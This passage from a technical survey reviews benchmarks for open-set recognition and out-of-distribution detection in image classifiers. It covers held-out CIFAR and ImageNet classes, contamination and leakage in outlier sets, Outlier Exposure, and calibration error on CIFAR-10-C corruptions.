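As with CIFAR-8-2, the difficulty of the six-class split depends on which classes are held out. If automobiles are known and trucks are unknown, the outliers have wheels, windscreens and roads in common with a known class, and a network is likely to classify many of them as automobiles with high confidence. This should be a harder test than holding out frogs, although openness is the same.

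Of the 210 possible draws, 164 split at least one pair of similar classes, either automobile and truck or cat and dog, so that one is known and the other unknown. Only one draw separates the six animals from the four vehicles, and it is probably one of the easiest, since the classes most similar to each vehicle are also unknown.

The variation in scores between draws is harder to establish. Vaze and colleagues plot the results for individual draws, but their table gives only averages over five. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition* also reports averages over five runs without their spread. A reader of either table can't tell whether a one-point lead is larger than the variation between draws. It is best to compare methods on the same draws, so that the difficulty of the classes affects all of them.

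Vaze and colleagues measured the effect of similarity directly by building easy and hard splits. In a collection of bird photographs labeled with 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, they computed how often each attribute occurs in each species. They trained on 100 species and sorted the rest by how closely their attributes matched those of any training species. With the largest logit as the score, AUROC was 0.883 on the easy species and 0.793 on the hard ones.

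They did the same on ImageNet, using distances in its tree of categories, and AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the harder set of 1,000 unknown classes. When they drew unknown classes at random, raising the number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, even though openness rose from 18% to 59%.

### Accuracy on the known classes

The other large influence is how well the network recognises the known classes. Across several benchmarks and three training methods, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC. Part of this correlation must come from pooling the benchmarks, because networks score high on both measures for handwritten digits and low on both for small photographs of many object types. On ImageNet alone, the correlation across different architectures was 0.88 for the hard unknown classes and 0.63 for the easy ones.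 Among ResNets of different sizes, it was almost perfect.

Longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing made the standard classifier more accurate. They also raised its AUROC on the six-class split from 0.677 to 0.901, which closed most of the gap to specialised methods. Many of the gains that earlier papers credited to new methods could therefore have come from better training.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, found a weaker link between accuracy and AUROC in a much larger sample of 525 ImageNet classifiers. The rank correlation was 0.65 overall but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth, so accuracy is less useful for choosing between two good models.

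Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data its minimum is a calibrated classifier. A network that generalises better should be closer to that minimum and give low confidence where it is likely to be wrong, including on new classes. But the mathematics doesn't support the extension to new classes, because the guarantee covers only images drawn in the same way as the training images. A network can be calibrated on all of those and still be certain that every truck is an automobile.

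The score that did best in their tests was the largest logit, which they used in place of the confidence because softmax discards information about the overall size of the logits. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 13, 11 and 10, but outliers tend to produce smaller logits. The largest logit is not a probability, so it must be converted before its calibration can be checked against accuracy. Galil and colleagues also found that using it worsened results for most of their 525 models, though it helped some vision transformers considerably.

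### Calibration with an added unknown class

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition* measured ECE on the six-class split. It reserved a tenth of the training data for temperature scaling and rejected test images whose highest predicted class probability fell below a threshold. The results below are for a ResNet. OpenMax is an earlier method that uses the network's activations to estimate whether an image belongs to an unknown class.

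| Test | Accuracy | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 | 83.2% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Six known, four unknown classes | 60.3% | 34.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, with OpenMax | 63.2% | 33.5% | 19.7% |

If the network was overconfident throughout before scaling, its mean confidence was about 95% and it was right 60% of the time. Temperature scaling helped but left an ECE of 23%, compared with 1.1% in the ordinary test. This is expected when the temperature is fitted only on known classes, because the fit uses no images of trucks or frogs. Two other architectures gave similar results. On a dataset of house numbers, the ResNet's open-set ECE fell only slightly, from 22.0% to 20.4%.

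These figures depend on the share of outliers in the pooled test set as well as on the network's behaviour. Here the share is 40%, because four of the ten classes are unknown. A classifier that never rejects anything gets all 4,000 outliers wrong. If it is calibrated on the known classes and has a mean confidence of 80% on the outliers, its ECE can reach 0.4 × 80%, or 32%. If outliers made up only 5% of the test set, the same network's ECE would be at most about 4%.

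With six known classes, the product that gives the probability of the added "unknown" class is at most about 0.335, and reaches that maximum when the network spreads its probability evenly. A network that recognised every known image with full confidence and gave an even spread for every outlier would be right every time, but its confidence in the "unknown" predictions would be only 33.5%. The gap between accuracy and confidence on the outliers would be 66.5 points, and the ECE would be 0.4 × 66.5%, or 26.6%. That is higher than the real network's ECE after temperature scaling.

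That calculation applies if the product is the confidence of a rejected image. The paper introduces the product for its Brier score and does not state the threshold or which confidence it uses to compute ECE after a rejection. Its main finding is that a temperature fitted on known classes leaves much more error in the open-set test. This is plausible and consistent across architectures, but the exact ECE values are a poor baseline for other methods.

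### Larger versions on ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has few classes and small images. Two larger splits apply the same idea to ImageNet. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, built ImageNot, which has 266 known and 266 unknown classes. They passed the images through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and averaged its internal features for each of the 1,000 classes. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the two closest groups of classes until two large groups remained. They took the known classes from one group and the unknown classes from the other.

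As in the CIFAR splits, both sides come from the same dataset. But ImageNot divides the classes at the top of the tree, which keeps similar classes together. This makes it more like the split into animals and vehicles than like a random draw, which would probably be harder.

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz measured ECE on the known classes alone and used the outliers only for detection. For a ResNet-50 with standard training, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 5.0% to 4.6% and the AUROC of entropy-based outlier detection from 0.869 to 0.864. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known validation images, the unscaled network rejected only 38% of the outliers, despite its AUROC of 0.869.

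Galil and colleagues grade the difficulty instead of leaving it to a draw. Their known classes are the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes, and the unknown ones come from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection to which these belong. They first removed classes that overlap with a known one, such as "bear", which includes the known class "brown bear", or "pool table", whose pictures usually show the known class "pool ball". The rest of the procedure runs separately for each classifier:

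1. Take 200 images of each unknown class, 150 to estimate its difficulty and 50 for testing.
2. Compute the classifier's mean confidence on the 150 images. This is the severity score of the class.
3. Sort the classes by severity and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Pick eleven groups, from the least severe (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the most severe (level 10).

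The severity score of a class equals its ECE if every known-class prediction on an outlier counts as wrong. At level 10, all 525 classifiers came close to chance at telling outliers from known images. Some classes are hard for nearly every model. The viceroy butterfly differs from the known monarch butterfly by a black line across its hindwing, and every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Most other classes were at different levels for different models.

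Because each model gets its own outliers, two models' scores at level 5 come from different images. Galil and colleagues argue that comparisons at level 10 are still fair. If model A does better on its own hardest classes than model B does on B's, then A also beats B on B's hardest classes, because A does at least as well on those as on its own hardest. This assumes that the classes with the highest mean confidence also give the lowest AUROC, which is only approximately true because AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their mean.

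### Held-out images in the data a detector is fitted on

A class is unknown only if its images are kept out of everything used to build the model or the detector. Plain confidence needs no fitting beyond a temperature, but many outlier detectors store the network's internal features for the training images (the fit set) and score a new image by its distance from them. If a network is trained on all ten classes and cats are declared unknown afterwards but left in the fit set, new cat images will tend to lie close to the stored ones, and the detector will score them as familiar.

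Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this error in an experiment with scanned documents. Memos were the unknown class, but both the network's training data and the fit set contained them. The detector rated memos as more typical than other documents, so its AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

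He turned the case into a diagnostic with two conditions. A linear classifier trained with labels on the network's features must separate the suspect class from the known ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the best detector fitted without outlier labels must score below 0.65. A class that the network has trained on forms a distinct cluster, so it is easy to separate with labels, but the detector accepts it because that cluster is in its fit set. A new class that is hard to detect tends to be harder to separate even with labels.

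Balachandran tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Both missed leaks involved CIFAR-10 cats, which lie at the edge of the training features, so the detector scored them as somewhat unusual even when the fit set included cats. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The two datasets have closely related classes. These error rates are rough, since all 52 cases reuse the same four trained networks.

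A more reliable check is to refit the detector without the suspect class. Across the 20 leaks, the best AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class in the fit set and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. The higher values are still not proper open-set results, because the network was trained on labeled examples of the class. A proper result requires retraining the network on only the remaining classes.

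Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no leak of this kind, only the same false alarm again. This result is reassuring about outliers from other datasets, where the mistake is hard to make, but it is weak evidence about splits within one dataset, where one missing filter in the code is enough to cause a leak.

### Backbones that have already seen the unknown classes

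The second leak comes from pretraining. Many studies start from a backbone, a network that has already learned general features from a large image collection, and that collection may contain the "unknown" classes. *Open Horizons* trains only a linear layer on top of frozen backbones, including CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web. Although the linear layer is trained without trucks or frogs, CLIP was almost certainly trained on many images of both, with captions naming them.

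*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, calls this information leakage and considers it a weakness of current benchmarks, which mostly use common objects. It notes that the leakage can help a model recognise an outlier whose category it has already learned, but can also lead the model to assign the outlier to a known class because of features it learned earlier.

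The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Vaze and colleagues noticed that a vision transformer did better on unknown ImageNet classes than expected from its accuracy, and that its pretraining data had included categories from those classes. Galil and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved detection, most clearly at the lower severity levels, but their outliers also come from ImageNet-21k. More varied training data could explain both results without any leak.

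*Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) separates the two explanations better. It trained one ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without the classes that would later be unknown, then tested both on Office31, which contains photographs of office objects. Their accuracy differed only marginally, and the second network's smaller training set could account for some of the difference. This is good evidence that the leak can be harmless. However, the experiment measured accuracy on seen and unseen classes, not confidence, and its backbone was trained on ImageNet labels, whereas CLIP is trained on captions that could name almost anything.

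For CLIP, the evidence is less direct. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared versions trained on two web collections and found that the source of the data affected outlier detection more than its quantity. This fits the idea that the content of CLIP's training data matters, but the collections differ in many ways besides their classes. Galil and colleagues found that the best CLIP model beat 96% of the other classifiers on average, yet fell below the median at severity 10. They suspect this is because some class names share a word, as "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" do, which leads CLIP to place those classes close together. A high average for CLIP can therefore hide poor results on the outliers that most resemble a known class.

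A direct test would train CLIP twice, once with the captions and images of the unknown classes and once without, and compare its confidence on those classes, but this would take a lot of compute at web scale. On CIFAR-10, it is easy to keep the unknown classes out of training because a network can learn the six known classes from scratch. Vaze and colleagues wanted a pretrained backbone for their bird, car and aircraft splits. ImageNet contains some of the same classes as those splits, so they chose a backbone trained without labels on photographs of places.

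## Outliers from other datasets and artificial outliers

Holding out classes, as in the six-class split of CIFAR-10, requires training a new classifier for every choice of classes. The most common method avoids this by taking the outliers from another dataset. Researchers can then train one network on every class of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and test it on any number of outlier sets.

Outliers for CIFAR usually come from SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), Textures (47 kinds of pattern, such as stripes and bubbles), Places365 (365 kinds of scene), LSUN (scenes such as bedrooms and churches) and Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels). Researchers shrink these pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, ignore their labels and record the network's confidence.

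A calibration test should penalize high confidence on an image labeled as an outlier only if the image shows none of the known classes, and should reward low confidence only if it results from what the image shows rather than from how someone processed the file. Some widely used test sets fail one or both of these conditions.

### Near and far outliers

OpenOOD, a benchmark and code library that Yang, Wang and colleagues released in 2022, sorts outlier sets into near and far groups by how much their content resembles the training classes. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show animals and everyday objects. The far group contains handwritten digits, SVHN, Textures and Places365. OpenOOD leaves out the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 images that show CIFAR-10 classes.

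Near outliers are usually harder to detect than far ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, cite AUROC values for ImageNet classifiers of 0.51 to 0.81 on near outliers and 0.54 to 0.97 on far ones, depending on the detection method. It is also less clear what counts as a mistake on near outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no class in common, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, point out that CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks while CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks. When CIFAR-100 is the outlier set for CIFAR-10, a network gets the same penalty for labeling a pickup "truck" at 90% confidence as for labeling a mushroom that way.

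Even so, an outlier's group is only a rough guide to how hard it is to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues used a standard CIFAR-10 network's confidence to detect several kinds of far outlier. AUROC was 0.918 for house numbers but only 0.799 for Rademacher noise, in which every colour value is one of two extremes, chosen at random. The noise was harder to detect even though it looks nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

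### Artificial outliers for testing and for training

Noise is the simplest artificial outlier, and it cannot contain a known object by accident. It is used mainly for testing. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) includes 17 kinds of synthetic image, among them plain black, white and grey ones, as "unit tests" for ImageNet classifiers. Each kind has 400 images with the file sizes and formats of real ImageNet pictures. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%.

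A blocked or broken camera can easily produce a black frame, so failing to reject such images matters in practice. For one network trained only on ImageNet, plain confidence rejected every black, white and grey image. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's features for an image lie from those of the training classes, accepted all of them. On photographs of unknown classes, the two scores performed almost equally, falsely accepting 65% and 66%. Bitterwolf and colleagues count failed unit tests such as these separately, because an average over all outliers would hide them.

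Other artificial outliers serve mainly to train networks to give low confidence to images outside their classes. In *Know Your Space*, Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2022) make outliers by distorting medical training images, for example by shuffling patches or applying filters. The distorted images keep much of the colour and texture of the originals but lose their structure. The "calibrating" in the paper's subtitle refers to the scores of an outlier detector, not to agreement between confidence and accuracy.

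*OpenMix* (Zhu, 2023) adds a "reject" class to the network and blends outliers with training images, giving the blends soft labels. An equal blend of a cat image and an outlier would have a target split between "cat" and "reject".

Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS) generates artificial outliers as points in a network's feature space rather than as images. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) compute the network's internal features for the training images and find those far from their nearest neighbours, at the edge of the known data. They sample new points around these, keep the ones farthest from the training features, and train the network to separate them from real features. These points cannot test a whole classifier because they skip the layers that turn an image into features.

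Training on artificial outliers may improve outlier detection only slightly or not at all. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on images distorted with noise, it quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. They also tried images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic pictures, but these raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896. Further training with a large and varied set of real photographs as outliers raised it to 0.972.

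### Outlier Exposure and its calibration test

That last step is Outlier Exposure, the method for which Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper. They start from a trained classifier and continue training with the loss

L = −log p_y(x) + λ × H(U, p(x′))

averaged over training images x with label y and outliers x′. H(U, p) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction, and λ is 0.5 for images. The second term is lowest when all classes get the same probability, which is also the target that dynamic regularization sets for high-loss images.

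CIFAR-8-2 draws its training and test outliers from the same two classes, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues draw them from different datasets. For CIFAR, they train with images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. They then test on Textures, SVHN and other datasets. A good result therefore shows that the model also has low confidence on outliers from new sources.

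How much training on outliers helps depends on their variety. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only training outliers came from CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier clearly improved when the outliers went from 10 to 30 CIFAR-100 classes, but hardly improved further with 50. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as the whole collection.

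To test calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues mix outliers into the ordinary test set. In all their experiments, they use one outlier for every five in-distribution images when measuring detection, and presumably do the same for calibration. They argue that confidence on the outliers should be low because these images have no class. The natural way to include them in a calibration score is to count every prediction on them as wrong.

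As in the six-class split of CIFAR-10, the score then depends on the share of outliers. With one outlier for every five ordinary images, a network that is calibrated on the known classes and has a mean confidence of 70% on the outliers gets an ECE of about 11.7%, a sixth of 70%.

The paper reports a relative of ECE, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

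RMS error = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If the outliers in the example all had a confidence of 0.7 and were alone in one bin, ECE would be 11.7% and RMS error 28.6%. If they were spread over the bins so that every bin had the same gap, both measures would be 11.7%. RMS error is therefore higher when overconfidence is concentrated in one bin, although that would make the outliers easier to find.

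Counting every outlier prediction as wrong also favours tasks with many classes. A network that was certain and correct on every known image and gave uniform predictions on every outlier would still have an RMS error of 4.1% with ten classes, but only 0.4% with a hundred. Replacing the confidence p with (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes, removes this error by mapping a uniform prediction to zero.

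On these mixed sets, Outlier Exposure with temperature scaling gave a lower RMS error than temperature scaling alone. This is plausible because Outlier Exposure can lower confidence only on outliers, which a single temperature cannot do. The paper's detection figures need careful reading because Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged as outliers at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Most later papers, including those on ImageNet below, treat ordinary images as the positive class instead.

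### Traces of resizing

Shrinking LSUN scenes to the size of CIFAR images leaves traces that depend on the method. Reducing an image from 256 to 32 pixels across turns each 8×8 block of pixels into one. Averaging the block gives a smooth result, while sampling only a few of its pixels gives jagged edges and speckles. If the CIFAR images are smooth and the outliers are speckled, a detector can tell them apart without using their content.

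Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *CSI*, a paper on a detection method, that the popular resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet contained artificial noise from the resizing, which made them easy to distinguish from CIFAR. They therefore made new versions with a better resizing procedure. Results on the old "LSUN (resize)" and "ImageNet (resize)" sets still appear in the literature, and may reflect sensitivity to this noise more than the ability to recognise unknown objects.

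A network can also learn the same kind of shortcut during training. In text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure worked much better after they processed the outliers to look more like the ordinary data. They explain that without this step, a network may find easy cues to where an input came from.

A useful control in a calibration test is to process the ordinary test images the same way as the outliers. For example, one could enlarge CIFAR images to the size of the LSUN originals and shrink them again with the same code. If the network's confidence also drops on these images, at least part of its low confidence on LSUN comes from the resizing.

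### Known objects among the outliers

Contamination is the opposite problem, and makes good networks look bad. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet and found known classes in every set. They distinguish two causes. In categorical contamination, a class in the outlier set is a known class under another name or a subset of one, such as "hayfield" for ImageNet's "hay". In incidental contamination, the main subject is unknown but the picture also contains an object from a known class. For example, photographs of table knives often include a plate, which is an ImageNet class.

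Both penalise correct recognition. One picture shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the test counted this as a failure. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the animal "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) later tested a strong ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L, on the full sets and on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. Each entry in the table gives the result for whichever of 21 detection methods did best in that case. The contamination rates come from the original audit, which ignored unclear images, and each is uncertain by up to about five points.

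| Outlier set | Images with a known class | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB, easy classes | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB, hard classes | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
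| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The overlap shown in the table also affects some results from held-out classes. The SSB sets are the easy and hard ImageNet splits of Vaze and colleagues, and COOD is the benchmark of Galil and colleagues. Galil and colleagues had already removed overlapping classes by name, but more than a third of the COOD images still showed a known class. All the sets in the table except Places, Species, Textures, OpenImage-O and the plants come from the larger ImageNet collection, where categories can overlap even if their names don't show it. An "alley cat", for instance, may belong to one of ImageNet's cat classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and difficult outlier set requires checking the images by hand.

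Contamination would distort a calibration score even more directly. Suppose 57% of the supposed outliers show a known class, as in Species. Network A recognises these objects with a mean confidence of 0.9 and has a mean confidence of 0.2 on the real outliers. For network B, these means are 0.5 and 0.3. If every prediction counts as wrong, ECE equals the mean confidence, which is 0.60 for A and 0.41 for B. On the real outliers alone, it is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so contamination reverses the networks' ranking.

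### What cleaning does to the ranking of detectors

The evidence that cleaning changes real rankings is more mixed. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared confidence and the Mahalanobis distance for one vision transformer before and after removing contaminated images. FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for confidence and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance on Species, and by 19.6 and 26.3 points on Places. Contamination had therefore made the difference between the two methods look smaller than it was.

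They also built a new set, NINCO ("no ImageNet class objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose the classes by hand and inspected every image, using a list of the five ImageNet classes a network rated most likely as a reminder. They removed any image that showed even part of an object from an ImageNet class, and any doubtful case.

ViM, which combines features and logits, was the best method for a vision transformer on the older sets. The Mahalanobis distance was best on NINCO, and a variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, rose from sixth place to second. With plain confidence as the score, models pretrained on captioned web images led on the older sets, but ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, overtook them on NINCO. However, NINCO also contains different classes from the older sets, so these changes can't all be due to contamination.

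For EVA02-L, the method with the lowest FPR95 differed between the full set and the cleaned sample in seven of the eleven cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images and the leading methods often have similar scores. The drop in FPR95 after cleaning is much better established than any particular change in which method ranks first.

A clean set can still contain very difficult images. With the Mahalanobis distance, the best vision transformer accepted as inliers 98% of NINCO's images of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 69% of its images of spaghetti bolognese, which it confused with carbonara. A similar network trained on the larger ImageNet collection, where "fur seal" is a class, labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly, so they can be recognised.

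### ICONIC-444: controlling what enters the picture

Krumpl and colleagues prevented contamination when they took the pictures. Their dataset has 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small objects, such as almonds, wheat grains and shards of glass, photographed as they fell past the camera of an industrial sorting machine. The operators ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs. Every picture has the same blue background, so a known object cannot appear behind an unknown one.

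The known classes are foods, split into four tasks that range from 7 almond products to 324 kinds of food. Near outliers are other foods, and far outliers are non-food objects from the same machine. "Extreme" outliers are photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures. There are also 25 kinds of synthetic image that imitate camera failures and damaged data.

Krumpl and colleagues call the dataset free of contamination. They bought pure material from suppliers and plant breeders and used classifiers to flag suspicious images for inspection. This procedure makes the claim credible for glass among almonds. The claim is less certain for the 12 varieties of wheat, where only an expert might notice a stray grain in a sack, and a classifier trained on the same sacks could miss an error that affects a whole class.

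On the known classes, calibration was good, with ECE between 0.4% and 4.8%. The outlier results were much worse:

| Score | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, FPR95 | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| GRAM, FPR95 | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

These are averages over the four tasks and two network architectures. GRAM compares correlations between features inside the network with those for the training images. It rejected almost every extreme outlier, perhaps because ordinary photographs lack the blue background, so this column is probably weak evidence about recognising objects. By contrast, plain confidence did only slightly better on landscapes than on other foods.

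The study reports ECE only for the known classes, and FPR95 does not measure how confident the model was on the outliers. Still, the result shows that a model can have a low ECE on ordinary test images yet separate outliers from them very poorly, even when the outliers look nothing like the training data.

Krumpl and colleagues also report FPR99, the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that lets 99% of good items through, because a sorting machine that discards 5% of good food would be too wasteful. At this threshold, a detector based on confidence accepted 81% of outliers on average, compared with 62% at the usual 95% threshold.

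### Fi-ImageNet-1k: outliers from inside ImageNet

Clean outliers from other sources can still differ from ImageNet in style or processing. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by taking outliers from the ImageNet validation set. A recent project to relabel its 50,000 images had assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators independently examined each of these, using a description from a language model, reverse image search results, the original label and a selection of similar ImageNet classes. They accepted an image as an outlier only if they could name what it showed and saw no object from the 1,000 classes in it. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements.

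The result is 655 outliers of 522 kinds. Another 962 images turned out to show a known class, and the annotators set aside 980 as ambiguous.

The set is far harder than its predecessors. With the best of 21 detection methods, EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Because the set has only 655 images, the 65.0% is uncertain by about four points, far less than the 48-point gap. Plain confidence gave an FPR95 of 70.5%. No combination of classifier and method in that comparison got below 64.4%, though some models that match images with text reached about 51% when given a list of likely wrong answers to choose from.

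It is harder to tell whether the outliers are clean, but the annotators were careful and one experiment supports their labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave eight image-and-text models the names of the 522 outlier classes as alternatives, and mean FPR95 fell to 13.8%. The models should not have matched the images to the names so well if most of the names were wrong.

However, the relabelling project had declared 474 of the candidates outside all ImageNet classes, and the new annotators found a known object in 197 of these. Careful people can evidently disagree about such images, and nobody has yet checked the final 655 independently. Some of the accepted cases are debatable. For example, an image originally labelled "honeycomb" is now labelled "hexagonal pattern", and one originally labelled "valley" is now labelled "small waterfall", although waterfalls are often in valleys.

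Another difficulty is that each of these images got into ImageNet because people accepted it as an example of a known class. The training images were selected in the same way, so they probably contain similar mistakes. At the same rate of 1.3%, about 17,000 of the 1.28 million training images would be mistakes. A network may therefore have been trained on photographs of diesel locomotives labelled "electric locomotive", although the annotators count diesel locomotives as outliers.

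If such a network labels a new diesel locomotive "electric locomotive" with high confidence, the prediction is correct by the original validation labels but counts as a false acceptance in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The confidence may match how often ImageNet's annotators used that label for diesel locomotives. Part of the 65% may therefore reflect how closely networks reproduce the annotators' labelling habits. Measuring how much would require removing such images from the training set, retraining the network and repeating the test.

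## CIFAR-10-C: corrupted copies of the test images

CIFAR-10-C consists of corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. Each copy keeps its original label from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas the outliers in the earlier constructions have no correct class. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the dataset alongside ImageNet-C, which is made from the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions are noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, all added by software.

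### How the copies are made

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, or 750,000 images in total. Most of the corruptions imitate problems that occur in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and frost when ice forms on the lens. Where possible, the corruption programs also vary the damage within each severity, so that, for example, each image gets a different fog pattern.

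The 750,000 images are copies of only 10,000 photographs, so they carry less information than 750,000 different photographs would. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog in the clean photograph, it will probably make the same mistake on many of the copies. Adding more corruptions therefore does little to reduce the chance error that comes from the choice of test photographs.

### Seven methods under increasing corruption

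Ovadia and colleagues used these images to test calibration in 2019. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then measured ECE on 80 corrupted versions of each test set (16 corruption types at five severities). Besides standard training and temperature scaling, they tried five methods that average several predictions. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages over 128 passes. An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution over the network's weights and averages over draws from it. The other two methods apply dropout or SVI to the last layer only.

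The table gives the quartiles of ECE across the corrupted versions of the test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower | median | upper | ImageNet: lower | median | upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
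| SVI | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Last-layer SVI | 5.8% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Every method's calibration got worse as the corruptions became more severe. Temperature scaling, though fitted only on clean images, cut the median ECE on CIFAR-10 from 12.7% to 4.9%. It helped least on the corruptions that harmed calibration most. On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, its ECE was still 18% or more, while the ensemble's upper quartile was 11%. On mild corruptions, temperature scaling had lower ECE than the ensemble, perhaps because averaging ten networks leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on easy images.

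An ensemble can lower confidence on some images more than on others, which a single temperature can't do. Suppose five networks classify a badly blurred cat. Three give "cat" a probability of 0.9, and two favor "dog" and give "cat" only 0.05. The average for "cat" is 0.56. On a clean photograph, all five would give "cat" about 0.9, so the average would stay near 0.9. Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did better only because it was bigger. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but they still take five times as much compute to train and run as one.

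The methods ranked similarly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but differently on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, where SVI performed best. The Brier scores in the study's appendix reach 0.747 on CIFAR-10, so they must be sums over the classes, without the division by the number of classes that appears in the main text's formula.

### What the clean images do to the temperature

A temperature fitted on clean images helps on corrupted ones only if it moves confidence in the right direction. Networks from 2019 were typically overconfident on clean images, so the fit gave a temperature T above 1. This lowered confidence on all images, including the corrupted ones, where it was much too high.

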